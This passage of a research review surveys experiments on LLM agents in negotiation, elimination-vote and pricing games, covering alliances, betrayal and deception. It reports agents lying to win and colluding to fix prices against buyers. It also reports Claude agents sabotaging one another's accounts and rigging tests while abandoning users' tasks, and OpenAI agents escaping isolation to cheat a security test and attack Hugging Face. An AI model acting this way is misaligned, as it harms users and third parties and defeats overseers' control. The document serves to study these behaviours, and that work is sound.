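Loyalty to allies may have held back OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models. It stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, but its lead over Kimi K2 was only 0.65 points with negotiation, compared with 3.1 points without it. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take its allies' territory. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but judging by their p-values (0.79 with negotiation and 0.021 without), a change of this size in o3's lead could easily be chance.

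Accounts of individual games give a different impression of o3. Every's *would your llm ever lie to you* describes a game in which o3 organized a coalition against Germany when it seemed about to win, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then took the victory for itself. Protecting Germany made strategic sense because it preserved a counterweight to o3's own allies. The same article reports that Claude models remained cooperative even when they needed to deceive others to survive. These accounts cover only a few games with 2025 models, but they show that o3 did not always put its alliances first.

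Duffy and colleagues also studied how an agent might win back partners. They replayed a moment when every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which had almost no effect. All the other players were copies of Mistral Small, so the result may not hold for agents in general.

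Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that in human games too, players whose messages built rapport tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year, with a correlation of 0.20. Winners used all the tactics the researchers studied more than other players did, even after an adjustment for the strength of their positions. Friendly messages may have helped them win, but players who are doing well may also have more to talk about.

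### Loyalty as a norm, a misjudgement or an investment

An agent may keep an agreement because it has a norm of keeping promises, because it does not see that breaking the agreement would help it win, or because it expects a good reputation to be worth more than the immediate gain.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, removed the effect of reputation by ending the game after one move. They told each agent in its prompt that it had publicly announced a certain move, showed it what the others had announced, and let it choose its real move in private. Across nine models and six games, agents broke these promises in 56.6% of cases. Agents took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those to gain at the group's expense.

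These agents seem to have given more weight to harm to the group than to the promise itself. In most of their explanations for breaking a promise, they showed little or no awareness that they were breaking one. But the software had made the promises for them, and an agent might treat a promise as less binding if it did not choose to make it. Also, none of the six games had a single winner, so agents could consider the group's interests without giving up their chance of winning.

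In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In a public goods game, both Claude and GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. A general norm of honesty should have affected the first round too, so these agents probably changed their behaviour in response to the results.

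More honesty doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, because an agent can become honest by announcing a selfish move and then making it. Going back on an announcement can also benefit others. Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish but then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2 agents, which ordered the expensive one. Researchers therefore need to check who gained from a broken promise before calling it a betrayal.

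Whether keeping an agreement benefits an agent depends on who would find out about a betrayal and how many more times the players will meet. In So Long Sucker, everyone hears the deal and sees whether the players keep it. In the territory game, conversations are private, and players see only the attacks they make or suffer. A betrayed player can warn the others, but they may not believe the warning. A reputation for loyalty should therefore help an agent less in the territory game, and it can't help in the next game because the agents won't remember this one.

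The results of O'Neill and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when honesty would be the better strategy. Instructions to deceive increased an agent's win rate by 10.5 percentage points, and being unable to negotiate reduced it by 9.9. If all its opponents refused to talk to an agent in later games because it had lied, it would lose almost as much in the next game as it had gained by lying, so honesty would be better if it expected to meet them at least twice more. If only some of them refused, it would take more games. The researchers ran only single games, so agents had no such reason to be honest, and those that deceived more seem to have won more.

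This suggests that the average agent was honest even when it hurt its chances of winning, either from habit or because it misjudged the situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, kept the most agreements and also won the most, so keeping agreements may have helped it win, although it may have won for other reasons.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by replaying a single moment many times, as Duffy and colleagues did with Turkey. It should be a moment when an agent can probably win by attacking an ally it has promised not to attack. Half of the replays would omit the promise from the history but keep the board the same. If the agent rarely attacks in those replays, it has probably missed the opportunity, and its behaviour is not evidence of loyalty.

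Suppose an agent attacks when it has made no promise but holds back when it has promised not to attack. The experimenters could state in the prompt that attacking gives a 90% chance of winning and holding back gives 30%. If the agent now attacks, it had misjudged the odds. If it still holds back, the experimenters could change what happens after the game. In one version, the players never meet again and nobody learns what the agent did. In the other, they play ten more games, and every opponent sees the agent's record. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a similar design, in which agents rate one another after each negotiation and carry these ratings into the next.

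An agent that stays loyal only for what it expects in return would attack in the first version and hold back in the second, while one with a strong norm of keeping agreements would hold back in both. Lowering the agent's chance of winning if it doesn't attack, from 30% to 10% and then to zero, would show how much it is willing to give up to keep its word.

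## How agents remove rivals

In the conquest games, agents remove rivals, and sometimes allies, by attacking them. In other games, they vote a rival out, pay it to leave, or deprive it of something it needs to keep going, as A and C did to B in the queue.

Enough votes can remove any player, however strong. If seven agents vote and the one with the most votes against it leaves, a bloc of three decides the result whenever the other four split two and two. An agent has reason to remove the strongest player, which is the most likely to win if it stays. But a weaker player that is about to vote against the agent may be a more immediate danger, and a player without allies is the easiest to remove because nobody will organize to save it. Theory doesn't determine which of these considerations should take priority, but it does predict that an agent will keep allies it can beat later and drop the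 others.

### Agent Island and its jury

*Agent Island*, by Connacher Murphy, describes a voting game based on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven models play under code names. In each round, every player picks someone for a private talk, then all give a public speech and vote in secret. The player with the most votes leaves, and the game breaks ties at random. After five eliminations, the two finalists each give a last speech, and the eliminated players choose the winner as a jury.

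Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while a player with average luck and skill would win 14%. Murphy also estimated a skill score for each model, where a player's chance of winning is its score divided by the total for all seven players. GPT-5.5 has the highest score, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six opponents, each with a score of 1, GPT-5.5 would win about 48% of the time.

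GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games, so it must have reached the final in at least 45% of them, compared with 29% for an average player. Its success therefore came at least partly from avoiding elimination, not just from persuading juries.

A juror can no longer win, so it can use its vote to repay or punish a finalist without affecting its own result. A juror that cared only about that result would have no reason to prefer either finalist. But players who expect jurors to remember how they were treated have a reason to return favours and keep promises throughout the game, even to players who are about to leave.

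Suppose A, its ally B and a third player C are the last three, and A has the deciding vote. The four existing jurors would split evenly in a final between A and either opponent, so the player removed now becomes the fifth juror and decides the winner. A has a better chance of winning if it stays loyal to B. If A removes B, A will probably lose, because it has just betrayed the fifth juror. If A and B remove C, C has much the same grievance against both, so A has about an even chance of winning.

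The answer changes if three of the four jurors prefer B to A. A would then get at most two votes in a final against B, and it needs three to win. A can win only if it removes its ally B, faces C in the final, and persuades B to vote for it anyway.

Murphy quotes at length from one game, in which two players, XTFR and ZJLW, had agreed before the first vote to protect each other. Their pact lasted until only they and a third player, PXBB, remained. XTFR had made similar agreements with both of the others, so it had to break one. It voted out ZJLW and told the jury that this showed it was "rule-first, not loyalty-first", but the jury chose PXBB.

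XTFR had voted against four of the five jurors, and PXBB against three. PXBB had also told two of its targets that it had voted against them. Either difference could have swayed the jury, but so could the final speeches, and this is only one game. Murphy cautions that the models received no explicit reward for winning, so they might behave differently when more is at stake.

### Why would a juror favour its own company?

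Murphy then examined games whose finalists came from different companies. Jurors from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other jurors to vote for that finalist (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), based on about 1,800 votes. Some of the other jurors came from the opposing finalist's company and presumably favoured that finalist, so the difference between same-company jurors and neutral ones is probably a little smaller.

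The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic. Only OpenAI's figure is individually statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, Google's true figure could be from about −3 to 24 points and Anthropic's from about −2 to 9, so the order of the companies is uncertain.

An effect of this size would occasionally change the winner. If four jurors are equally likely to vote either way, they split two and two 37.5% of the time, and the fifth juror decides. Raising that juror's chance of voting for a finalist by 8.3 percentage points raises the finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points. OpenAI's 15.7-point effect would raise it by about 6.

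The players see only code names, so a juror cannot look up which company made a finalist. It might recognize a familiar style, or favour that style without recognizing it. Models from one company may also have learned similar ideas about good play, and so find the same speeches convincing. Or the juror and the finalist may have allied earlier because they got on well in private talks, in which case the juror is returning a favour.

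Part of the effect could also be a statistical artefact. Murphy adjusts for how popular each company's finalists are on average, but not for how popular each model is. GPT-5.5 played in far fewer games than most leading models, presumably because it joined late. If the later games also had more OpenAI jurors, GPT-5.5's popularity would look like company loyalty. A separate baseline for each finalist model would remove this problem.

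A related experiment suggests that hiding the names prevents most of this behaviour. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), 9 to 25 agents voted to remove one another in a game called Exclusion. The agents came from up to five families of models with downloadable weights. Each removal needed about two thirds of the votes, and the whole group succeeded if it shrank to a set size in time. No agent gained by protecting its own family or lost anything by leaving.

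The researchers looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes and scored how well the clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. Without family labels, the score was between 0.02 and 0.08. When each agent could see every player's family, it rose to between 0.55 and 0.76.

The agents followed the labels rather than recognizing their relatives. When the researchers gave every agent a false family, the clusters matched the false families (0.55 to 0.69) much better than the real ones (0.03 to 0.29). Colour labels had a similar effect. Factions made it harder for agents to agree on whom to remove, and groups of 12 with true labels succeeded only 61% as often as groups without labels.

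Labels can't explain the preference in *Agent Island*, where nobody sees any, but the text itself may be a weaker cue. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models assign slightly higher probability to text written by their own family, regardless of how it is labelled. This tendency did not create visible factions in Exclusion, but that method might not detect a preference as small as eight points, and jurors in *Agent Island* read much longer speeches.

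Two changes to the jury vote would help explain why OpenAI models favoured OpenAI finalists. First, another model could rewrite every message and speech in the same plain style. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause. Second, models that had not played could read the full record and vote. If the OpenAI models among them still favoured OpenAI finalists, they could not be repaying an ally.

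### Betrayed partners in the Elimination Game

Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* (2025) uses similar rules but gives private talks a larger role. Eight models each make a short public statement, then rank the others as partners for private conversation. They exchange private messages in three stages, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words, before voting in secret. When two players are left, the eliminated players vote one of them out.

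In the March 2025 results, GPT-4.5 Preview and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were nearly tied for first among 24 models. By Mazur's points system, they each outlasted a little over 60% of their opponents, compared with 38% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in last place.

Mazur measures how often each model betrays players it has talked to in private, and how often those players betray it. The measure is useful, but it can count votes against players the model never promised to protect. It also depends on how many players are left. A model voting at random among seven opponents would betray its only partner one time in seven. With three players left, a model that has talked to both of the others has to betray one of them. A fairer measure would count only votes against players the model had promised to protect, and would exclude votes where it had no other choice.

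The messages Mazur prints show agents thinking ahead to the jury. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to break with its closest ally, which was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to help remove a player because the player's "jury appeal outweighs ours". Theory predicts both moves against a strong or popular ally. But Mazur chose the quotations because they are entertaining, so we can't tell from them how common such reasoning is.

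Agents also had to explain each vote. According to Mazur's summaries, many voted against players they saw as long-term threats, often because those players were building alliances. But voters removed QwQ-32B in the first round for being too cautious about alliances, and Mistral Small 3 partly because its messages were generic. Some voted against GPT-4o mini because it seemed isolated or because removing it would make them few strong enemies.

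Almost any behaviour can apparently serve as a reason for removal. Most players in this game talk about alliances, so talking about them does not explain why a particular player was eliminated. Mazur would need to compare eliminated players with survivors who behaved similarly. The jury summaries have the same limitation. Jurors often said they preferred finalists with integrity, but losing finalists may have made and kept just as many promises as the winners.

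### Buying a rival out

Mazur's Buyout Game of 2026 adds money, which players can transfer to one another and use to buy one another out. Unlike a friendly vote, a payment shows the size of a favour. An observer can also check whether the receiver later pays it back.

Buyouts are harder to justify than votes if the players compete for a fixed prize. Suppose three equal players compete for $90, so each expects $30. If A pays C to leave, A's chance of winning rises from a third to a half and its expected winnings rise to $45. C should ask for at least $30, so A would lose $15, while B would gain $15 without paying anything. Even if B paid half the price, A and B would only break even.

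A buyout makes more sense when C underestimates its chances or prefers certain money to a risky chance at more. The price also falls if A and B can threaten to vote C out for nothing, because C should accept a small payment if it believes they will otherwise carry out the threat. An agent that pays the full $30 to remove an equal rival is probably miscalculating or assuming that rivals should always be removed. An agent that pays for an ally's safety and later gets the money back is easier to understand.

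In the card game Coup, a player can spend seven coins to make an opponent lose one of its two cards, and a player without cards is out. Saba Imran had language models play it with and without discussion. Games with discussion lasted slightly longer, which Imran takes as a sign of less aggression. But discussion could also prolong a game by helping weaker players coordinate against the leader, so the length alone doesn't show that the agents became less aggressive.

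### Starving a rival

Mao and colleagues used their Alympics platform to build the Water Allocation Challenge, an early survival game in which agents bid for water and die without it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* as unequal competition for a limited resource.

In an auction like this, agents can eliminate a rival without intending to. Suppose three agents each need one bucket of water a day, but the well provides only two. They earn $10, $8 and $5 a day and have no savings. The two richer agents can always bid a little over $5, so the poorest gets no water. After it dies, there is a bucket for each survivor, so the price can fall almost to zero and both profit from the death.

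If an agent can survive one day without water, all three can live. The well provides six buckets over three days, enough for each agent to drink on two days. The agents could take turns going without, but each would have to trust the others not to bid when their turn came. The two richer agents would be doing the poorest a favour it could hardly force them to do. In theory, they have little reason to do this unless they expect to need its help later or care about its survival.

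The winning bids would look the same whether an agent wanted water for itself or wanted a rival to die. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter could give a rich agent enough stored water for the rest of the game and see whether it keeps bidding. If it does, when the only effect is to keep water from someone else, it is deliberately starving a rival. Starving a rival would not always be in the agent's interest, since the small models in Cleanup gained hardly anything by freezing the outsiders.

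*Survival Games* (2025) places a robot controlled by a language model in a simulation with two humans. All three need food to survive, and they can cooperate, deceive or steal. The benchmark scores the robot's behaviour with a survival-based measure and an adapted version of MACHIAVELLI, an existing test of unethical conduct. DeepSeek models frequently hoarded resources, while OpenAI models showed more restraint.

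Prompts designed to override a model's safety training also led to significantly more unethical actions, even from the restrained OpenAI models, while prompts encouraging cooperation markedly reduced them. Hoarding in this setting therefore depends partly on the prompt. It doesn't prove that an agent is trying to eliminate anyone, because an agent that fears running out of food has an ordinary reason to store it. Each simulation had only one language-model agent, so the results can't show whether two such agents would ally to starve a third.

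### Do agents strike the strongest?

The most direct evidence comes from Battle Royale, a shooting game that is a larger version of the three-way duel. Game theorists call that duel a truel, and Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* traces the name to Martin Shubik, who co-invented So Long Sucker.

Huang, Li and colleagues had ten copies of a model play a shooting game, with chances of hitting that ranged from 35% to 80%. They recorded how often players aimed at their most accurate opponent. At the start, a player choosing at random would do so about 11% of the time. The rate was between 20% and 36% for three versions of GPT-3.5, 67% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-4 Turbo. Among the Llama 3.1 models, it rose with size, from 36% for the smallest to 78% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

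By 2024, several models usually aimed at the strongest opponent when the prompt gave each player's strength as a number. Larger models did this more often, which is consistent with calculation. But it may require little calculation, because a model could have learned the simple rule "shoot the most dangerous player" from text about such puzzles.

Following that rule can also be a serious mistake. In one game with GPT-3.5, the last three players were numbers 7, 8 and 10, and it was player 7's turn. If the numbers follow the order of accuracy, their chances of hitting were 65%, 70% and 80%. Player 7 would have about a 72% chance of winning if it missed on purpose, like the worst shot in the three-way duel, but only about 39% if it aimed at player 10.

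Player 7 shot at player 10, and player 8 then shot at player 7. The benchmark counts player 7's choice as correct because player 10 was the strongest opponent. A model that chose not to shoot would lose points for the better move, so a score near 100% does not mean that the model plays well. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives a simpler case in which all three players are perfect shots with unlimited rounds, and nobody wants to be the first to eliminate an opponent.

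Agents seem worse at identifying the strongest opponent when they have to work it out from play. In a second phase of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, one person played So Long Sucker against three agents in each game. The person won 88.4% of the 605 completed games. Yet when the agents captured a pile, they directed 86% of their attacks at other agents and 14% at the person.

Two of each agent's three opponents were agents, so random targeting would have directed about 67% of attacks at other agents at the start, and less as agents dropped out. The agents therefore attacked the person, who was the strongest player, less often than they would have by chance. They may not have noticed that the person was ahead. But an agent can hit only players whose chips are in the pile it captures, so skilled people may have avoided attacks by keeping their chips elsewhere.

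The article also argues that being ignored helps an agent win. Qwen3 32B won more often against people than the other models did, and it received only 3.9% of the attacks by people, compared with 51.1% for Kimi K2, but most of this difference comes from how often each model played. In the line-ups that the article lists, Kimi K2 filled 942 places and Qwen3 only 95. Per place, people attacked Kimi K2 about 3.6 times and Qwen3 about 2.7 times, so they did not ignore Qwen3, though it may have gained a little from drawing less attention.

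Evidence that agents remove the nearest threat comes mainly from their stated reasons for voting. In the printed *Agent Island* game, a player called FDDZ voted against ZJLW to protect its own ally, QSZX. FDDZ described ZJLW as the "connective tissue" of a bloc that had voted against QSZX in the previous round. ZJLW said it had voted for someone else in that round, so FDDZ may have misjudged who threatened its ally. FDDZ also chose the best-connected opponent rather than the least connected.

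The average agent in O'Neill and colleagues' territory game mostly attacked players it had not been negotiating with. That suggests agents spare those they talk to, but a player with no ties to its attacker may still have many ties to others. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* comes closer to measuring connections across a whole group. In 90,720 four-player games, three agents shared a secret word, the fourth had a related one, and they voted on who was the odd one out. Coalitions that were more central in the network of votes were more effective (a correlation of about 0.87). This measures influence over a vote but doesn't show who gets voted out. Del Giudice and colleagues also measured who voted together without measuring whom they removed.

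There is direct evidence that some models target the strongest player when its strength is printed in the prompt. None of these studies directly tested whether agents prefer to remove the least connected player. The leaderboards of the voting games can't show whether agents target strong players, because they rate models by how long they survive or how often they win. A model that others kept removing early would get a low rating even if it was strong.

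The *Agent Island* logs would allow a better test. For each vote, a researcher could count how many players had already invited each candidate to a private talk, promised not to vote against it, or voted against it, with a separate count for each. The researcher could also use other games to estimate the skill of each candidate's model. Individual votes would be more informative than eliminations, since luck sometimes decides who leaves. In the printed game, QSZX reported receiving three of the six votes in round two and still survived, which is possible only if the game broke a tie in its favour.

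Players may avoid talking to someone they already plan to remove, so experimenters should assign conversations at random. They could also tell every player that one of them has a 40% chance of winning the final contest, while the others have 20% or less. This strongest player would have two private partners in half of the games and none in the other half. If it receives as many votes with partners as without, the agents are responding to its strength. If it receives more votes without partners, isolation makes it an easier target. Repeating the test with a weak player would show whether agents also vote against isolated players who pose no threat.

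## What alliances do to outsiders, and which rules change them

An alliance can harm people who aren't players in the game. When the two sellers in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game each cut their quantity from 5 to 3.75, they raised their combined profit by about 6, but buyers got fewer goods at a higher price. The price in that game falls by 1 for every extra unit on sale. If this reflects what the goods are worth to buyers, buyers lost about 22, because their benefit beyond what they paid fell from 50 to about 28.

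Between the sellers, this is cooperation. Once the buyers count too, the same moves look like collusion.

### A new risk or ordinary bargaining?

Huang and colleagues treat such alliances as a new kind of risk. They argue that safeguards on individual agents are not enough, because groups of agents fail in ways that nobody could predict from one agent alone. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarize a taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues (2025) that divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It treats markets as a standard setting for collusion and warns that agents may hide their coordination from the people overseeing them.

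Another concern, raised in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations, so they could stop competing without anyone proposing it.

The opposing case is that any sellers have a reason to keep prices up, and game theory already predicts when they can. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a profit of 5 each round. A seller that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of the 5 once, after which the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. With a chance d of another round, holding the price is worthwhile if

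(5/n)/(1 − d) ≥ 5, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five. On this view, the harm depends mostly on conditions that people can change, such as how many sellers compete.

The two views lead to different predictions. If agents only bargain in the ordinary way, prices should fall as more sellers join the market or as sellers care less about the future. If agents pose a new risk, they should keep prices high even where earlier pricing programs competed.

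### Three sellers and a loose definition

Huang and colleagues' pricing experiment is too small to settle this. In each of ten rounds, three sellers with identical goods and a cost of 10 set their prices at the same time. The seller with the lowest price makes the sale, and sellers that tie for lowest split the profit. All profit comes from the buyer, so an alliance between sellers creates no value here.

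The researchers ran the game five times with each of three prompts. They counted collusion in one run with the basic prompt, in none when they added advice to value long-term returns, and in three when they also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking persona. If the persona made no difference, the three collusive runs among the ten with the second and third prompts would all fall under the persona by chance one time in 12. The persona may have encouraged collusion, but five runs per prompt are too few to show that it did.

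The definition of collusion is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues say it requires joint profits above the competitive level and responses that make undercutting unprofitable, but they count a run as collusive if prices trend upward or the sale price stays at 15 or more. A rise from 10.10 to 10.50 could therefore count, although the sellers would earn almost nothing, while steady sales at 14 would not. Neither criterion shows whether the sellers would punish an undercutter. The researchers could have tested this by forcing one seller to cut its price halfway through and watching the others, as Yao and colleagues did with two sellers.

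They also describe the collusion as arising without explicit coordination channels, but each seller could broadcast a message every round, so some may have agreed on a price.

### Stronger evidence on price-fixing

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the best-known early experiment, first posted in 2024. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with a different model. In the original, two GPT-4 agents sold similar but not identical goods for 300 rounds. They could not send messages, but each saw the other's past prices and kept notes from round to round.

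Fish and colleagues ran 21 games with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the agents not to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged riskier tests and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the single-round Nash equilibrium under both prompts, and were higher under the first.

The researchers then returned to earlier points in some games, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed play. The agent set higher prices. This is better evidence of motive than the notes alone, because it shows that what the notes said affected the price. In theory, fear of retaliation is also what holds a price alliance together.

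Garra's repetition with DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a weaker version of the result. Prices ended above the equilibrium in 76% of games with the first prompt and 29% with the second. Simpler programs trained by reinforcement learning had reached high prices in the same kind of market before language models did, though they often needed long training.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such alliances break down. The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. A patient agent is one whose prompt tells it to value future profit.

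| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with little data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one of them a smaller model | 21% |

Most of these results fit the view that agents bargain in the ordinary way. Five sellers never settled on a high price within 1,000 rounds, and an impatient rival weakened the alliance. The exception is that three sellers raised prices further than two did. A difference in ability between sellers also gave buyers little protection, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

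*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that language-model agents behave differently from older learning programs. The sellers in the study offered identical goods, so the cheapest took the whole market and the temptation to undercut was at its strongest. Among the older programs, excluding a method called UCB, 20 of 21 pairings ended with prices near cost, although many needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language-model agents could keep prices well above cost when they saw the full list of past prices and set a new price every round.

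Other language-model agents in the same study received only summaries of their own past profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds. When they played one another, their prices moved towards cost. The set-up around a model can therefore determine whether buyers pay more. UCB also kept prices near the maximum when it played itself, so high prices in this market are not unique to language models.

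Open communication makes agreement much easier. Anthropic placed three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost in a pricing game and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Competing sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

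*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes agents that used messages to fix prices in an auction. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds through sealed bids, with an optional chat. The prompt did not suggest a use for the chat, but it described each agent as solely an "execution algorithm" and stated that another system handled risk checks, which may have discouraged the agents from considering the law.

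Sellers proposed minimum prices and arranged to take turns winning. In one message, a Grok 4 seller assigned all three sellers their prices for the round. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored the conduct for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores are based on what agents wrote and don't measure how much more buyers paid, and o3 was also one of the models tested. Even so, the quoted messages are clear evidence that models from several companies will propose a price agreement when they can chat with each other and have a profit goal.

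### Conflict and sacrifice on real tasks

Anthropic also tested agents on a task closer to ordinary work, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable one another's accounts and shut down one another's programs.

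At that stage the agents were fighting over one system, with no alliances or favours between them. The outcome depended on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then relented. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

A truce among all three agents resembles an alliance in which the outsiders are their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to keep. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set, keeping an agreement that left them with nothing. Few players in the single-winner games had reason to do that. Whether the losers were right depends on what their users would have wanted, but the agents settled the matter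 among themselves.

Having no agreement at all can be worse. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. Taking turns would have helped all of them, but they flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a real incident from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated during a security test, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat on the test. Some risked failing their own task in order to gather information for the group. The agents had formed an alliance, and its outsiders included Hugging Face, an AI platform that many of them attacked.

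The individual sacrifices were favours, but they don't fit direct reciprocity well, because an agent that ends its own run cannot collect a repayment. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an agent that was unsure whether to give up its remaining time until others repeatedly urged it to. Some agents that took such risks believed they had already spoiled their own scores, so they may have thought they had little to lose. A reply to the online post *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize* describes an agent that still had a score to protect, weighed the group's benefit against its own risk, and withdrew.

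The post suggests that OpenAI had trained the agents with rewards for the whole group's success, so they learned to give up their own score when this helped the others. The reply suggests, more simply, that they had learned to follow instructions from whoever was coordinating the work. i24NEWS cites the sociologist Or Rubin, who adds that human writing is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

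These agents were also not rivals, since one agent's pass did not lower another's score. Their sacrifices are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would give up for a competitor.

### Telling agents to behave

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to compete or be fair. Huang and colleagues found such instructions "often insufficient" in their wider set of experiments. Their pricing experiment did not test this, because none of its three prompts contained a warning.

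Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with 90 runs per condition and six pairings of models. Two sellers with several products could divide the market, each concentrating on some products and leaving the rest to the other. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs that had no rules. A prohibition in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion.

Keppo and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents normally charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the competitive price, barely above cost. A company would have little reason to use a prompt that removes almost all its profit, and a regulator could not easily check whether the company had used it. Each condition had only five runs, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

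Garra's results fall in between. The next table uses an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each figure comes from seven runs.

| Remedy | Index, "protect profitability" prompt | Index, "lower prices sell more" prompt | Runs above the competitive price, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
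| Damages taken from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The warning lowered the index by 0.33 under the first prompt, while switching to the second prompt without a warning lowered it by 0.74. An agent may respond better to a suggestion about how to compete than to a threat about what to avoid, although the second prompt also encouraged experimentation.

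Instructions can therefore work. They had large effects on some models, much as a list of ethical concerns made GPT-4.1 refuse Zeng and Rudzicz's secret tools. But they are unreliable, because their effect varies so much with the model, the wording and the market, and because the seller who writes the prompt profits from high prices. Nobody appears to have tried an explicit ban in the auction; the write-up leaves that for future work.

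### Changing what pays

Garra's damages work like a court that catches some overcharging and makes the seller pay for it. Each round, the software multiplies a seller's total overcharge so far by the chance of detection, which rises with the market price, and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. A seller with a total overcharge of $40 and a 10% chance of detection loses $4 that round. The agents see only their reduced profit and don't know the formula.

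Prices came close to the competitive level, but it is uncertain whether the software did better than a warning, since the difference between three of seven runs and six of seven could easily be chance. The software also knew the exact competitive price. A real authority would have to estimate it, and could penalize honest sellers if the estimate were wrong.

Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even though that seller set its prices at random around the old competitive level. Garra notes that part of the effect is ordinary competition for customers, so it does not prove that the new seller disrupted an alliance.

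There is better evidence for the enforced rules tested by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Their software published the rules and penalties in advance, checked the public results for signs of market division, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. It never changed an agent's decision directly. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to five (5.6%). The comparison with the written prohibition suggests that enforcement made the difference, though the agents under enforcement also received more information about the rules.

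Enforcement can also make a cartel more stable. Contracts like those that made Tewolde and colleagues' agents cooperate could require any seller that undercuts its partner to pay compensation. Charging for favours can also prevent useful ones, as when the guarantee fee in the queue left a job unfinished that free favours would have completed.

### Messages, prices and audits

Blocking private messages removes the easiest way to reach an agreement, but experiments suggest that it isn't enough to stop agents from coordinating. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without messages. In the auction, when sellers could no longer message each other, some made arrangements with buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed with one buyer that the seller would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52.

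The judge gave this conduct 9 out of 10 for illegality, although most markets exist so that buyers and sellers can agree on prices. The deal is harmful if it shuts out other traders or defeats the purpose of a sealed auction, and a count of suspicious messages cannot show whether it does either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 taxonomy of remedies by Idowu and colleagues that lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem.

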